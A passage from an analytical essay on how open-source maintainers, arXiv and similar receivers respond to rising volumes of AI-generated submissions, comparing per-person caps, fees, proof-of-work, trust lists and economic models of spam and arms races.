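Even a much harsher rule, a lifetime limit of one request per person, would have let through 1,074 of the 1,786 slop requests (60%) in Raskin and colleagues' sample.

### Three per person at DataFusion

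DataFusion set its limit at three after a discussion among its contributors. Lamb describes this as one of several attempts to bring the effort of reviewing closer to the effort of submitting. A script now labels prolific authors who probably put little work into each pull request. Maintainers close those requests much sooner than before if the author ignores comments or pastes in an agent's reply. Lamb had always been reluctant to close pull requests, but he came to feel that such people were in effect stealing his attention.

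DataFusion was short of computing capacity as well as reviewers. Its automatic tests ran on the capacity of its parent organisation, the Apache Software Foundation. They used to start within a minute or two, but on some days during the autumn flood they took more than seven hours. DataFusion therefore moved the tests for outside contributions to the contributors' own copies of the project, where they use the contributors' GitHub allowance, and the wait fell back to minutes.

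Running the tests in each sender's own copy of the code was a good solution to the computing problem, because each new sender arrives with a computing allowance. It probably deters very few senders, since most would not notice the computing it uses. A sender also controls that copy and could weaken the tests, so maintainers have reason to repeat them before merging anything important.

However, new senders do not bring reviewers with them, and the queue kept growing. Lamb had already mentioned the limit by 19 October, when about 500 requests were open, and on 1 December he wrote that the number was still climbing. The limit may have slowed the growth, but nobody can tell without a similar project that had no limit. It could not have stopped the growth, because 167 outsiders with three requests each are enough to keep 500 open, and many more newcomers were arriving each month than in June.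 People with permission to change the code are exempt from the limit and may also be opening more requests.

Lamb does not expect the number to fall. He plans to spend most of his time on people who use DataFusion and want to understand it, and to let much of the rest wait.

### Two papers a month at arXiv

arXiv is a website where researchers share papers before a journal has reviewed them. Its volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic scholarly standards. They used to slow down the rare person who submitted far more papers than anybody could plausibly write. As Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains, AI has made it hard to say how many that is.

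Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited every submitter to two papers per calendar month, with at most three active at a time. Before that, within about a year, it had stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an established author's endorsement, and announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop (Gault, 2026).

arXiv's limit is harder to exhaust by quick rejection than GitHub's. A rejected paper still counts towards the month's two, so a careless author gains nothing from a fast answer.

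Submissions to arXiv rose despite the author cap. It received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The October increase was 4.4%, compared with an average of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month of data is too little to show that the cap failed, since submissions vary with the academic year and might have risen further without it.

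But a cap on submissions per person does not stop the number of submitters from growing. Suppose 30,000 people submit one paper a month each and another 1,000 submit ten each, for a total of 40,000 papers. A limit of two per person cuts the total to 32,000 if everybody obeys it. If the number of submitters then grows by a quarter, 37,500 people submit one paper and 1,250 submit two, which brings the total back to 40,000. That would take about eight months if the number of submitters grew as fast as arXiv's submissions have.

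Some people will also get around the limit. It applies only to the person who submits the paper, so somebody with ten papers a month needs only five submitters. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) notes that arXiv's own guidance tells co-authors to coordinate who submits, and that a paper mill, a business that produces fake papers for sale, can rotate its submitters in the same way.

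Support tickets and waiting times may be a better test of the cap than the number of submissions. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up far more than their share of moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers. If the cap mostly removes papers that take up the most moderation time, moderators could have less work in a month with 42,152 submissions than in one with 40,363.

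Avasthi, who used Claude to help organise the argument, objects that a rule for everybody is a poor answer to a problem few people cause. The rule affects a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years' work, or a student posting the chapters of a thesis. If a moderator wrongly rejects a paper, its author loses half a month's allowance. Avasthi would prefer software that checks whether a paper's claims match its data, and faster treatment for authors who attach their data and code.

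That would be fairer if it worked, but arXiv would have to build the checks first, while it can already count papers. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its tools. Cohen (2026), who directs SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, writes that the site turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators and give itself time to write a policy. A moderator can usually apply this rule after reading the title and abstract.

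### Fees and deposits

A fee for each submission would apply no matter how many people were sending. Senders would then profit only when *p × R* exceeds *c* plus the fee. A deposit that senders lose only if the project rejects their work would act like the penalty *F*, which curl had no way to impose.

In an example with invented figures, a merged pull request is worth $50 to its sender. A careful sender spends $20 worth of time on the request, and a careless one spends 50 cents on an agent.

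| | Careful sender | Careless sender |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 60% | 10% |
| Average gain with no charge | $10.00 | $4.50 |
| Average gain with a $5 fee | $5.00 | −$0.50 |
| Average gain with a $6 deposit | $7.60 | −$0.90 |

With either charge, sending a careless request loses money on average. The deposit costs careful senders less than half as much as the fee on average, because they get it back 60% of the time.

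The main difficulty with fees is that people value money and acceptance so differently. Six dollars is trivial for a company that wants publicity for its security scanner but a lot for a student in a poor country. An attacker trying to plant malicious code in widely used software would pay a thousand times as much. A fee might also deter someone who has noticed a dangerous flaw and wants nothing for reporting it, which could be worse for the project than another week of low-quality submissions.

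Deposits would also create new work, because somebody would have to process refunds and settle disputes. A project that keeps the deposits from rejected submissions has a financial reason to reject good work. It could avoid that by giving the money to charity, or by keeping deposits only for obvious junk. But many people who offer to fix something for free would still resent having to put down a deposit first.

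### Proof-of-work

In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each email, rather than charging the sender money. The puzzle would take some computation to solve but almost none to check. This approach became known as proof-of-work. In a common version, the computer combines the message with a number and runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable string of digits. It tries different numbers until the string starts with enough zeros. The receiver runs the function once to check the answer.

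Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected in 2004 that no level of puzzle difficulty would stop spammers without hurting legitimate senders. Spammers who used botnets did not pay for the computation. If each puzzle took ten seconds, a spammer with 10,000 infected computers could still send 86 million messages a day, while a club with one computer would need more than eleven days to email a newsletter to 100,000 members.

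Proof-of-work is even less suited to agent-written pull requests, because each is worth much more than a spam message. If a processor rents for ten cents an hour, ten seconds of work adds about 0.03 cents to the cost of a request. To match the $5 fee in the example, the puzzle would have to tie up a volunteer's laptop for 50 hours.

Proof of work can still help where each visit is worth very little. Anubis is a free program that websites use to slow down AI crawlers, which download pages in huge numbers. Before showing a page, it sends the visitor's browser a hash puzzle. If the hash must start with four zeros and each digit can take 16 values, the browser needs about 65,000 attempts on average, which a modern laptop can complete in roughly a second. The browser then receives a pass for later pages.

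The puzzle protects a site partly because visitors must run a script to solve it. Simple crawlers download pages without running scripts, so they never get past the first screen. A better crawler, or an agent that uses an ordinary browser, can solve the puzzle once and keep the pass. The account that opened 12 pull requests at DataFusion in under three hours might have needed only one pass, which takes about a second of extra computing. People with old phones would wait longer, and those who block scripts could not get in.

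Afroz and colleagues suggest a version called "proof of engagement", in which contributors do some thinking instead of computing. A project would ask them why the change is needed and which alternatives they tried. Somebody who has worked on the problem can answer easily. Afroz and colleagues hope that agents will find it hard to keep appearing to understand through discussion and revision, but they don't say how soon agents will learn to. Lamb already gets quick, fluent replies to his review comments, so maintainers should not count on this test lasting.

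### Vouching for people

A trust list limits the number of senders directly. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released one called Vouch in February 2026. According to his description, reproduced in Willison (2026), people cannot contribute until somebody the project trusts has vouched for them, which takes one comment on an issue or discussion. A project can also block someone by "denouncing" them.

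According to Vouch's documentation (copy on Ecosyste.ms), even when effort can't serve as a signal, every project has maintainers it trusts and a larger group of active members it can probably trust. Vouch lets these people vouch for others. Each project decides whom to admit and what vouched users may do.

Vouching would have stopped much of the slop that caps let through, since people who send one careless pull request and leave seldom know anyone in the project who would vouch for them. It is less useful against a patient attacker, because a vouch doesn't predict what an account's owner will send next year. The account behind the xz backdoor would have been vouched for. Vouching also doesn't stop someone who takes over a trusted account.

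Somebody also has to decide whom to vouch for. If newcomers apply by writing a paragraph about themselves, their agents can write it, and the maintainers will have a queue of applications instead of code. An application is quicker to read but gives them less evidence to judge by. If the project admits only people its members already know, it avoids the queue but shuts out anyone without connections.

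If projects shared their trust lists, people wouldn't have to earn trust separately at each one. A Vouch list is a plain text file that a project can combine with other projects' lists, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, by the developer rosslazer, describes a program that collects these files from across GitHub and gives each person a score. A vouch counts for more if it comes from a project with many stars, which GitHub users give to show approval. Stars are an unreliable basis for this, because anyone who controls many accounts can give a project many stars.

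Shared lists also spread mistakes. Suppose an attacker approaches 50 projects, each with an independent 2% chance of vouching for them by mistake. If one vouch is enough for every project to accept them, the attacker has a 64% chance of getting in. Requiring vouches from three projects lowers that to 8%, but honest newcomers then need three vouches too. Denunciations could spread just as easily. Someone who fell out with one maintainer might be blocked by projects they had never contacted, with nobody responsible for hearing an appeal.

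### What practitioners would adopt

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about how they were coping and listed 11 measures. They then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one in their projects. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely". The researchers rated the effort themselves, based on the interviews.

| Measure | Effort | Likely to adopt |
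|---|---|---|
| Tighten automated tests and checks | Low | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious warning signs unread | Low | 71% |
| Check that contributors understand their work | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask about plans or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's purpose | Medium | 60% |
| Flag risky submissions by size, account age or timing | Medium | 58% |
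| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Review the contributor's intent before the code | High | 43% |
| Require verified identity or an endorsement | High | 39% |
| Share triage among more people | High | 34% |

Every high-effort measure is less popular than every low-effort one. That is understandable among people already short of time, but the easiest options have known weaknesses. Senders soon stopped filling in curl's disclosure form honestly, and agents can pass AutoGPT's strict tests with changes the project does not want. Tighter tests are still worth having, because a maintainer should not have to spend an evening finding out that a submission doesn't run.

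Only 48% would use AI reviewers as a first filter. One maintainer said that language models are very poor at detecting other language models. That is a fair criticism of agents that guess who wrote something, but it matters less for an agent that runs the code. The identity measure may have done badly partly because it combines passport checks with endorsements from known contributors. Checking a passport is a much bigger step than asking for an endorsement, and people who disliked either could have rejected both.

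The survey measures maintainers' intentions, not what projects have done. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and the popular projects in their study, so a small project with one maintainer might choose differently. None of the 11 measures is a fee, which suggests that these maintainers were not seriously considering charging contributors.

### Newcomers and unpaid work

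An open-source licence lets anybody use and change the code, but it doesn't entitle them to a maintainer's time. People who disagree with a project's rules can still publish their own version, so the case for letting volunteers limit their unpaid work is strong. Lamb adds that attention to newcomers leaves less for other people, and long-standing contributors now often wait weeks for his reply.

In October, Lamb set out in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* whose work he would review first. He favours people who use the software, people who have contributed before, pull requests that another contributor has approved, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Lamb admits that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem for newcomers, who need reviews to build up a record. He is confident that motivated people will find a way to get their work reviewed, but those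 who do may be the ones with the most free time or a colleague already in the project.

A project that shuts newcomers out loses little code at first. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that casual contributors made up 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the changes. The loss comes later, when maintainers leave and nobody has learned enough to replace them, which Afroz and colleagues call a "rigidity trap". Because newcomers take years to become maintainers, the project looks healthy for some time, and by the time anyone notices the shortage, it has missed several years of recruits.

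This prediction is reasonable, but nobody has had time to test it yet. There are early signs of the closing itself. In mailing-list messages that Afroz and colleagues read, one mentor said their organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. Another said several groups within the Python community were taking the year off from mentoring because of burnout. Mentors also complained of people grabbing the simplest "good first issues".

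Rahman and colleagues asked 239 people who review code, from 31 countries, how they treat AI-written pull requests. When they suspected that a newcomer had sent one without much thought, only 17% would give it no special handling, but only 13% would close it for looking like unmodified AI output. The most common answer, from 56%, was to have the newcomer show that they understood the change before anyone reviewed it. Another 38% wanted them to discuss the problem first. (People could choose several answers.)

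They also rated what makes a newcomer's AI-written work credible. A professional response to the first feedback was highly influential for 82%, evidence of proper testing for 81%, and an active GitHub profile for only 23%. These reviewers would probably see little value in GitHub's plan to exempt people from a limit because their account is old.

But some signals take the receiver more work to check than others. GitHub can look up an account's age automatically, whereas a maintainer learns how somebody responds to feedback only after writing some, which is the work a maintainer with 500 waiting requests is trying to avoid. Evidence of testing and a small, focused change are better signals for a first look, because a maintainer can see them immediately and a newcomer can supply them without any history. Agents can supply them too, but then the project at least receives a small, tested change.

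Rahman and colleagues conclude that fairness means "recoverable access, not identical treatment". Newcomers may face extra conditions as long as the project tells them what is missing and lets them try again. This is a sensible standard. A limit of three open requests meets it easily, since everybody starts with three. So does closing a request if a message explains how to reopen it with a test. A trust list meets it only if strangers can earn a place. Flue meets it only in part, since it refuses all outside code but still lets people propose ideas in discussions.

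An explanation need not take long, because a maintainer can write it once and reuse it. Some reviewers in the survey already answer obvious low-effort requests with a standard reply that asks for tests, context and confirmation that the sender understands the change. But each resubmission requires another review, and an agent can resubmit as often as the project allows. A project could allow one resubmission and ask for new evidence with each one after that.

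The survey covered only reviewers' views of what was fair. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience had discouraged them or put them off contributing again. Those people had dealt with human reviewers when there were fewer submissions, but a newcomer turned away today by a limit or a trust list may never hear from a person.

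## Where the contest could settle

Maintainers use limits and trust lists to reduce how much people send. But Plice, Pavlov and Melville (2009) argue in *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* that better filters lead people to send more spam, even though each message is less likely to get through.

### When better filters bring more submissions

Spammers compete for recipients' limited attention. A better filter blocks more of every spammer's messages, so one that does get through reaches an emptier inbox and is more likely to earn something. New spammers join until the next message earns only what it costs to send.

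The article gives no formula, but a short derivation shows when its claim holds. Let *N* be the number of messages sent and *f* the share that filters block, so that *D* = (1 − *f*)*N* messages arrive. Suppose each delivered message earns *a* × *D*^−(1+*k*), where *a* sets the scale and *k* measures crowding. If a message costs *c* to send, people stop joining when

(1 − *f*) × *a* × *D*^−(1+*k*) = *c*

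Solving for *D*, and then dividing by 1 − *f* to get *N*, gives

*D* = (*a*(1 − *f*)/*c*)^(1/(1+*k*))

*N* = (*a*/*c*)^(1/(1+*k*)) × (1 − *f*)^(−*k*/(1+*k*))

As long as *k* is above −1, a better filter reduces the number of messages delivered. It increases the number sent only if *k* is above 0, that is, when senders as a group earn less as more messages get through. Plice and colleagues have this case in mind, since they expect inboxes to fill until each new spammer reduces the whole industry's profit.

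Suppose people send 1,000 messages and a filter blocks half of them. The table shows what happens once it blocks 90%.

| *k* | Senders' total income as more gets through | Sent | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Rises | 200 | 20 |
| 0 | Stays the same | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.5 | Falls | 1,710 | 171 |
| 2 | Falls steeply | 2,924 | 292 |

When *k* is 0.5, people send 71% more messages and recipients get 66% fewer. If screening costs $1 per message, the total rises from $1,000 to $1,710. If each delivered message takes half an hour to read, reading time falls from 250 hours to about 85. The better filter is still worth having, even though it attracts more spam.

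Agent submissions fit this model better in some cases than in others. A project that pays for every confirmed bug has a *k* close to −1 while there are plenty of bugs left, because one person's award does not reduce another's. A better filter then makes careless reports less profitable. If maintainers merge a fixed number of pull requests a week, *k* is about 0, and filtering changes what they read but not how much people send. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) similarly assumes that new products share a fixed amount of attention. *k* is above 0 only if a crowded queue makes maintainers merge less. That seems to happen, since Tindle said a limit on open pull requests made AutoGPT's team want to review again.

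The model's other assumptions fit worse. Many senders overestimate their chances or just want to help, so they don't respond to small changes in the expected reward. In the model, screening also blocks everyone's messages equally, whereas a good screen blocks mostly junk. If it clears the queue for people who send good work, some of the extra submissions will be welcome.

The evidence from email is thin. Plice and colleagues point to a 2006 headline about spam doubling, but botnets were also making spam cheaper to send at the time.

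Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, come closer to a test on GitHub. Across 3,937 projects written mainly in Python, they compared 689 maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with others who had not yet used it. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from bots kept rising.

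Xu and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewer added to the burden by encouraging more submissions. That is plausible, but Copilot comments on pull requests without blocking them, so it may attract senders by giving them free feedback. Projects may also have adopted it because they expected more work. The study counts the requests that maintainers reviewed, so part of the increase could come from maintainers clearing more of their queue. Most of the bots followed fixed rules, and agent accounts sent only 1.7% of the requests.

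### Five possible outcomes

The contest between senders and receivers could settle in at least five ways, and different projects may end up with different ones.

| Outcome | What would make it last | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered coexistence | Screening is cheap and loses little good work | Email |
| Closure to outsiders | Strangers' work costs more to check than it is worth | SocArXiv's three months of turning away most papers about AI |
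| Entry by price or reputation | A fee or a record identifies good senders | Trust lists such as Vouch |
| Requests only, with the receiver's agents doing the work | Requests are quick to judge and the agents are reliable | Flue |
| Wasteful spending | Whoever stops spending first loses | High-speed trading |

### Living with a filter

Spam is still close to half of all email, but most people see little of it. Neither side can easily do better by changing its strategy alone, because spammers earn enough to continue and a provider that dropped its filter would lose its users. The random rules that Dritsoula and colleagues derive describe a similar balance.

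A stable outcome can still be expensive. Reiley and Rao's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) estimates that, for each dollar the offender gains, spam costs society about three times as much as car theft.

Plice and colleagues complain that defenders pay to identify spam, while spammers can see for free which messages the filter stopped. They suggest giving spammers false information instead, for example by running large numbers of fake email accounts that reply to advertisements.

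A maintainer can't do this without misleading honest people too. Explaining to newcomers why a project rejected their work is fair to them, but it also shows an agent what to change. That is harmless if the reason is a failing test, because the agent then has to fix the code. It is less wise to explain that a script rejected the request because the account was 20 days old.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), which models attackers and defenders who both use AI, reaches a similar conclusion about adaptation. In the model, attackers respond to good detection by investing in disguise, and to good triage by sending more. The outcome depends mainly on how much of what a defender learns in one place helps elsewhere. Microsoft can apply lessons this way across email, but most open-source projects see only their own queue.

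Filtered coexistence therefore looks most likely on large platforms, or in projects whose tests can check most of what matters.

### Closing to outsiders

Closing a project to outside submissions makes sense when finding a good one takes longer than doing the work. In the earlier screening example, a tenfold rise in junk meant maintainers spent 11 hours finding each good submission. A maintainer who could do the same work in five hours would be better off without outside submissions. As agents help maintainers do the work faster, more projects will reach that point, even if the quality of outside submissions stays the same.

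When one project closes, others may also receive more careless pull requests. Suppose 100 projects each get 50 a month. If 40 of them close and the senders move to the remaining 60, those projects get about 83 each, and some of them may close too. Nobody seems to have measured whether senders move, but Lamb's accounts with requests in more than 20 projects suggest it is easy.

Some projects restrict AI-written code for reasons that have little to do with volume. Research on these policies, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that projects also worried about legal risk, unclear authorship and who would be responsible for the code. Those projects might keep their restrictions even if their queues shrank.

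### Paying to enter, or being known

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) shows how, if papers become easy to write, reputation alone could decide how readers treat them. In its model, an author's reputation is the chance that one of their papers is correct. Readers can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. Suppose a reader gains 1 from using a correct paper, loses 2 from using a wrong one, and loses 0.2 by checking. Readers then ignore authors with reputations below 20%, check those between 20% and 90%, and trust those above 90%.

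As writing gets cheaper, more papers compete for the same reading time, so readers give up more by checking any one of them. At a checking cost of 0.5, readers check only authors between 50% and 75%. At a cost of two thirds, they check nobody and trust everyone above 67%.

This rule disadvantages newcomers and lets people at the top escape scrutiny. In a software project, those insiders may be the greater danger, as the xz backdoor showed.

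Peer review already gives reputation a lot of weight. Kuhle cites an experiment with a paper by a Nobel laureate and a junior researcher. The share of referees who recommended rejection was 65% when the paper named only the junior researcher, 48% when it named neither author, and 23% when it named only the laureate.

A fee does not depend on being known, but it can also exclude people. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, compares a fee with a quota that produces the same amount of reviewing. A quota makes each author choose their best manuscripts but, unlike a fee, gives no extra room to someone who has several excellent ones. However, when everybody has plenty of manuscripts, a fee high enough to limit the most successful authors can be more than another author's best paper is worth to them. Lawford derives the condition under which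 a quota gives reviewers papers that are, on average, at least as valuable as those they would get with a fee. arXiv's limit of two papers a month is such a quota, but arXiv has not reported whether authors now send better papers.

### What job applications lost

Reputation is a good substitute for reading the work only if it predicts the work's quality. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that reputation predicted quality poorly in another market where AI had made writing easy to produce.

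The data come from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they addressed the job. Proposals that nearly copied another by the same person got no credit for tailoring. The platform also recorded how long many applicants spent reading the job post and writing.

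Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a tailored proposal was evidence of effort. People who spent longer on an application wrote more relevant proposals and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. With employers, a proposal one standard deviation better than another improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250.

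By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those that people had spent longer on scored lower. The score no longer predicted who would do the job well. The average job drew 63 applications, up from 29, although Galdin and Silbert don't attribute all of that increase to AI.

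To estimate the damage, they built a model of the earlier market and removed all the information in proposals. In this simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. Workers were about 4% worse off overall, but employers were very slightly better off because they paid less for the weaker workers they hired.

That simulation is a limiting case, since employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. It also includes no new way for employers to test applicants. The loss was smaller in experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, where AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4–9%, according to Columbia Business School.

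The result about reputation is the most relevant to open source. The information employers could see about a worker, including their record on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. A GitHub history may be more informative, because a maintainer can read the person's earlier code, but that takes time. Maintainers also have more to lose than those employers did, because patches are already free and can't get cheaper when their average quality falls.

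Recruiters may learn to adjust. *Labor market signals* (2026), which is based on field experiments, reports that recruiters placed more value on good letters written by people once they knew that applicants were using language models. But this helps only when recruiters can tell which letters people wrote.

### Taking requests and doing the work inside

Flue's approach avoids some of this problem because its maintainers don't have to judge strangers' code. If they need ten minutes to judge a request, one request in ten is worth doing, and reviewing their own agent's change takes an hour, each accepted change takes two hours and 40 minutes of their time. The screening example took 11 hours per accepted change, not including fixes.

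But refusing code could simply move the flood to the requests. If bad requests grow tenfold, only one in 91 is worth doing, and each accepted change takes about 16 hours.

Whether that flood comes depends on what senders want. Someone who wants a merged change to show an employer gets nothing from filing a request, so *R* falls for them. A user whose program keeps crashing still has a good reason to write, and so do companies that advertise the bugs they find, which may send as many reports as before. This outcome should therefore suit projects troubled by people collecting contributions better than it suits curl, whose problem was reports, not patches.

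It also needs money for computing, which Vercel can afford more easily than a volunteer with one small library can.

### Spending that cancels out

Stock exchanges are a well-studied example of both sides spending more and neither gaining. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies exchanges that process orders one at a time, as they arrive. When public news moves a price in one market, an old price in another is briefly wrong. The fastest firm can profit by trading at the old price, even if it is ahead by only a tiny fraction of a second.

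Firms therefore pay to be slightly faster than each other. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a private cable built in 2010 for $300 million. Budish and colleagues found that competition had only raised the speed needed to win these opportunities, without making them smaller or rarer. A firm that stops investing in speed loses its share to the others. If all the firms stopped together, they could share the same profits and keep the money they now spend on speed.

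Their remedy is to change the rules. An exchange could collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at once in an auction. Firms whose orders arrive in the same interval would compete on price, and being a thousandth of a second faster would rarely help.

Some submissions have the same problem. If a project pays $1,000 to the first person who reports a particular bug, and ten equally good senders look for it, each can expect to earn $100 on average. Each might spend nearly that much on agents, so together they could spend almost $1,000 to find a bug that one of them could have found for $50. A project could instead collect pull requests for an issue over a week and choose the best one, which would remove the advantage of being first. Senders would still benefit from submitting several attempts unless the project also limited those. Waiting a week would be a bad idea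 if the bug were a dangerous vulnerability.

AI reviewers can produce a less obvious kind of waste. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) quotes Garicano's prediction that authors will run a journal's AI referee on their papers before submitting, so the journal's own run "will find nothing new". In the paper's model, this is exactly right only if authors fix everything the tool flags. The journal's check might still be useful, because authors could skip their own if the journal stopped. Their corrections may also improve the paper, so the spending isn't necessarily wasted.

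Showing that an arms race over pull requests was wasteful would require evidence that both sides were spending more while the merged code was no better. There are no good figures on this yet, because senders' costs are mostly private and the quality of merged code is hard to measure.

### Can growing effort favour the defence?

When an attacker and a defender increase their effort in the same proportion, the effects do not always cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study this case in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* In one of their models, a program has ten unknown flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If each side finds *x* flaws, the attacker has *x*(10 − *x*)/10 usable ones on average.

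When both sides search harder, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. When each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. After that, the defender finds more and more of the same flaws as the attacker, and when both find all ten, the attacker has none it can use.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are enough to produce this pattern. A full defence of any one weak point must stop an attack there. The defender must be able to cover every weak point fully with enough effort. With less effort, there must be gaps the attacker can use. The attack must achieve something if it succeeds at even one point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

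Vulnerability reports at curl could meet these conditions. The code contains a limited number of flaws, and once the project's own tools have found nearly all of them, outsiders' agents will have little to report. Although shared blind spots weaken a panel of AI reviewers, they help the defender here, because an attacker with similar search tools finds fewer flaws that the defender has missed.

curl doesn't seem to be there yet. OSS-Scanner's second batch of findings were all of low severity, which may be an early sign that the serious flaws are running out, but two batches are too few to show a trend. New code also brings new flaws, so the project has to find them faster than its contributors add them.

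Junk submissions don't meet the conditions, because there is no limit on how many people can send. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of missile defence is a closer match. Each defensive missile has a chance *P* of stopping the incoming one it is aimed at. If the attacker fires *A* missiles and the defender fires *D*, with *D* now counting missiles instead of delivered messages, the expected number that get past the defence is

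*A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If attacks (*A*) and defences (*D*) both double, twice as many attacks get past. Defence never catches up unless the defender can fill the sky with missiles, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is possible.

Suppose a screening agent stops 90% of junk, so checking 1,000 junk submissions once lets 100 through. If the junk grows to 10,000 submissions, one check on each lets 1,000 through. To get back to 100, the receiver needs two independent checks on each, or 20,000 in all. With 100,000 junk submissions, it needs three independent checks on each, or 300,000 in all. A hundredfold increase in junk therefore requires 300 times as many checks to keep the number that get through at 100.

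Even this is optimistic, because checks that run on the same model may not make independent mistakes. Extra checks also reject more good work. If each one wrongly rejects 10% of good submissions, two independent checks together reject 19%.

A project can move away from the missile case by testing what a change does. A change can break a program in many but limited ways, so tests can eventually cover most of them, though they cannot show whether anybody wants the change. It is therefore reasonable to hope that defence eventually wins in finding flaws and testing code, but not in triage in general.

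### A good cycle and a bad one

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* that peer review could settle in either of two states under the same rules. In their model, authors write papers either to get accepted or to explore something uncertain, and reviewers either read carefully or rely on quick signs of quality. Each group gradually shifts to whichever approach is rewarded more.

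Let *x* be the share of authors who write for acceptance and *y* the share of reviews that are superficial. Authors do better by writing for acceptance when *α* + *βy* > 0, and reviewers do better by reading superficially when *γ* + *κx* > 0. With the invented values *α* = −0.4, *γ* = −0.6 and *β* = *κ* = 1, authors prefer to write for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are superficial, and reviewers prefer to read superficially once more than 60% of authors write for acceptance.

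If 30% of authors write for acceptance and 20% of reviews are superficial, both shares fall towards zero. If the shares start at 70% and 50%, both rise towards 100%. When only one share starts above its threshold, the outcome depends on the exact starting point and on which group changes faster.

In the bad state, a careful reviewer gets little reward for the extra work, and an author who explores is unlikely to impress a superficial reviewer. But if a conference paid for careful reviews until both shares fell below their thresholds, it could stop paying and the good state would continue.

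Liu and colleagues use illustrative numbers and describe the model as a warning, not a forecast. The model has two stable states only if each group's behaviour changes the other's rewards enough, and nobody has measured the size of this effect. In ICML's trial, changing the rule on AI use had almost no effect on scores, which gives some reason to doubt that this effect is strong, though the trial did not compare careful reviews with superficial ones.

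*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) describes a related cycle in which tired reviewers make less reliable decisions, giving weaker papers a better chance of acceptance and leading authors to submit more of them. It proposes a lottery that removes some papers before review. Losing a few papers at random can be worthwhile if it makes decisions about the rest accurate enough.

### Do cheaper models help both sides equally?

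Senders and receivers can buy the same models at the same prices, but that does not guarantee an even contest. In Kuhle's model, the outcome depends on how the cost of writing compares with the attention needed for checking. If both fall tenfold, readers check papers from the same range of authors as before. There are ten times as many papers, and each takes a tenth of the attention to check. Readers begin checking papers by less well-known authors only if the attention needed for checking falls faster than the cost of writing.

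The filter model leads to a similar condition. If sending becomes ten times cheaper, the number of submissions that reach a person stays the same only if the filter passes a tenth of the share it did before, such as 1% instead of 10%. People then send ten times as many submissions. If each check also costs a tenth as much but the receiver now needs two per submission instead of one, the total cost of screening doubles.

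Another difficulty for receivers is that part of their work still needs a person. Suppose judging a pull request takes 30 minutes, and agents take over everything except the ten minutes in which a maintainer decides whether the project wants the change. Even if the agents are free, judging still takes a third of the effort it did before, while sending may take only a hundredth. Projects can let agents make that decision too, but then nobody may notice when the software starts going in the wrong direction.

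Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, finds that losing information can do harm even when an editor makes the best possible decisions. In the model, researchers know how good their projects are, but the editor sees only how ambitious each one looks. When ambitious papers are hard to produce, weaker researchers rarely attempt them. As production gets easier, so does imitation, and the editor has to demand more ambitious work to tell stronger researchers from weaker ones. That work takes longer to review. Beyond some point, making papers even easier to produce no longer increases the amount of knowledge that reviewers verify, and may reduce it. Reviewers then have less reason to volunteer.

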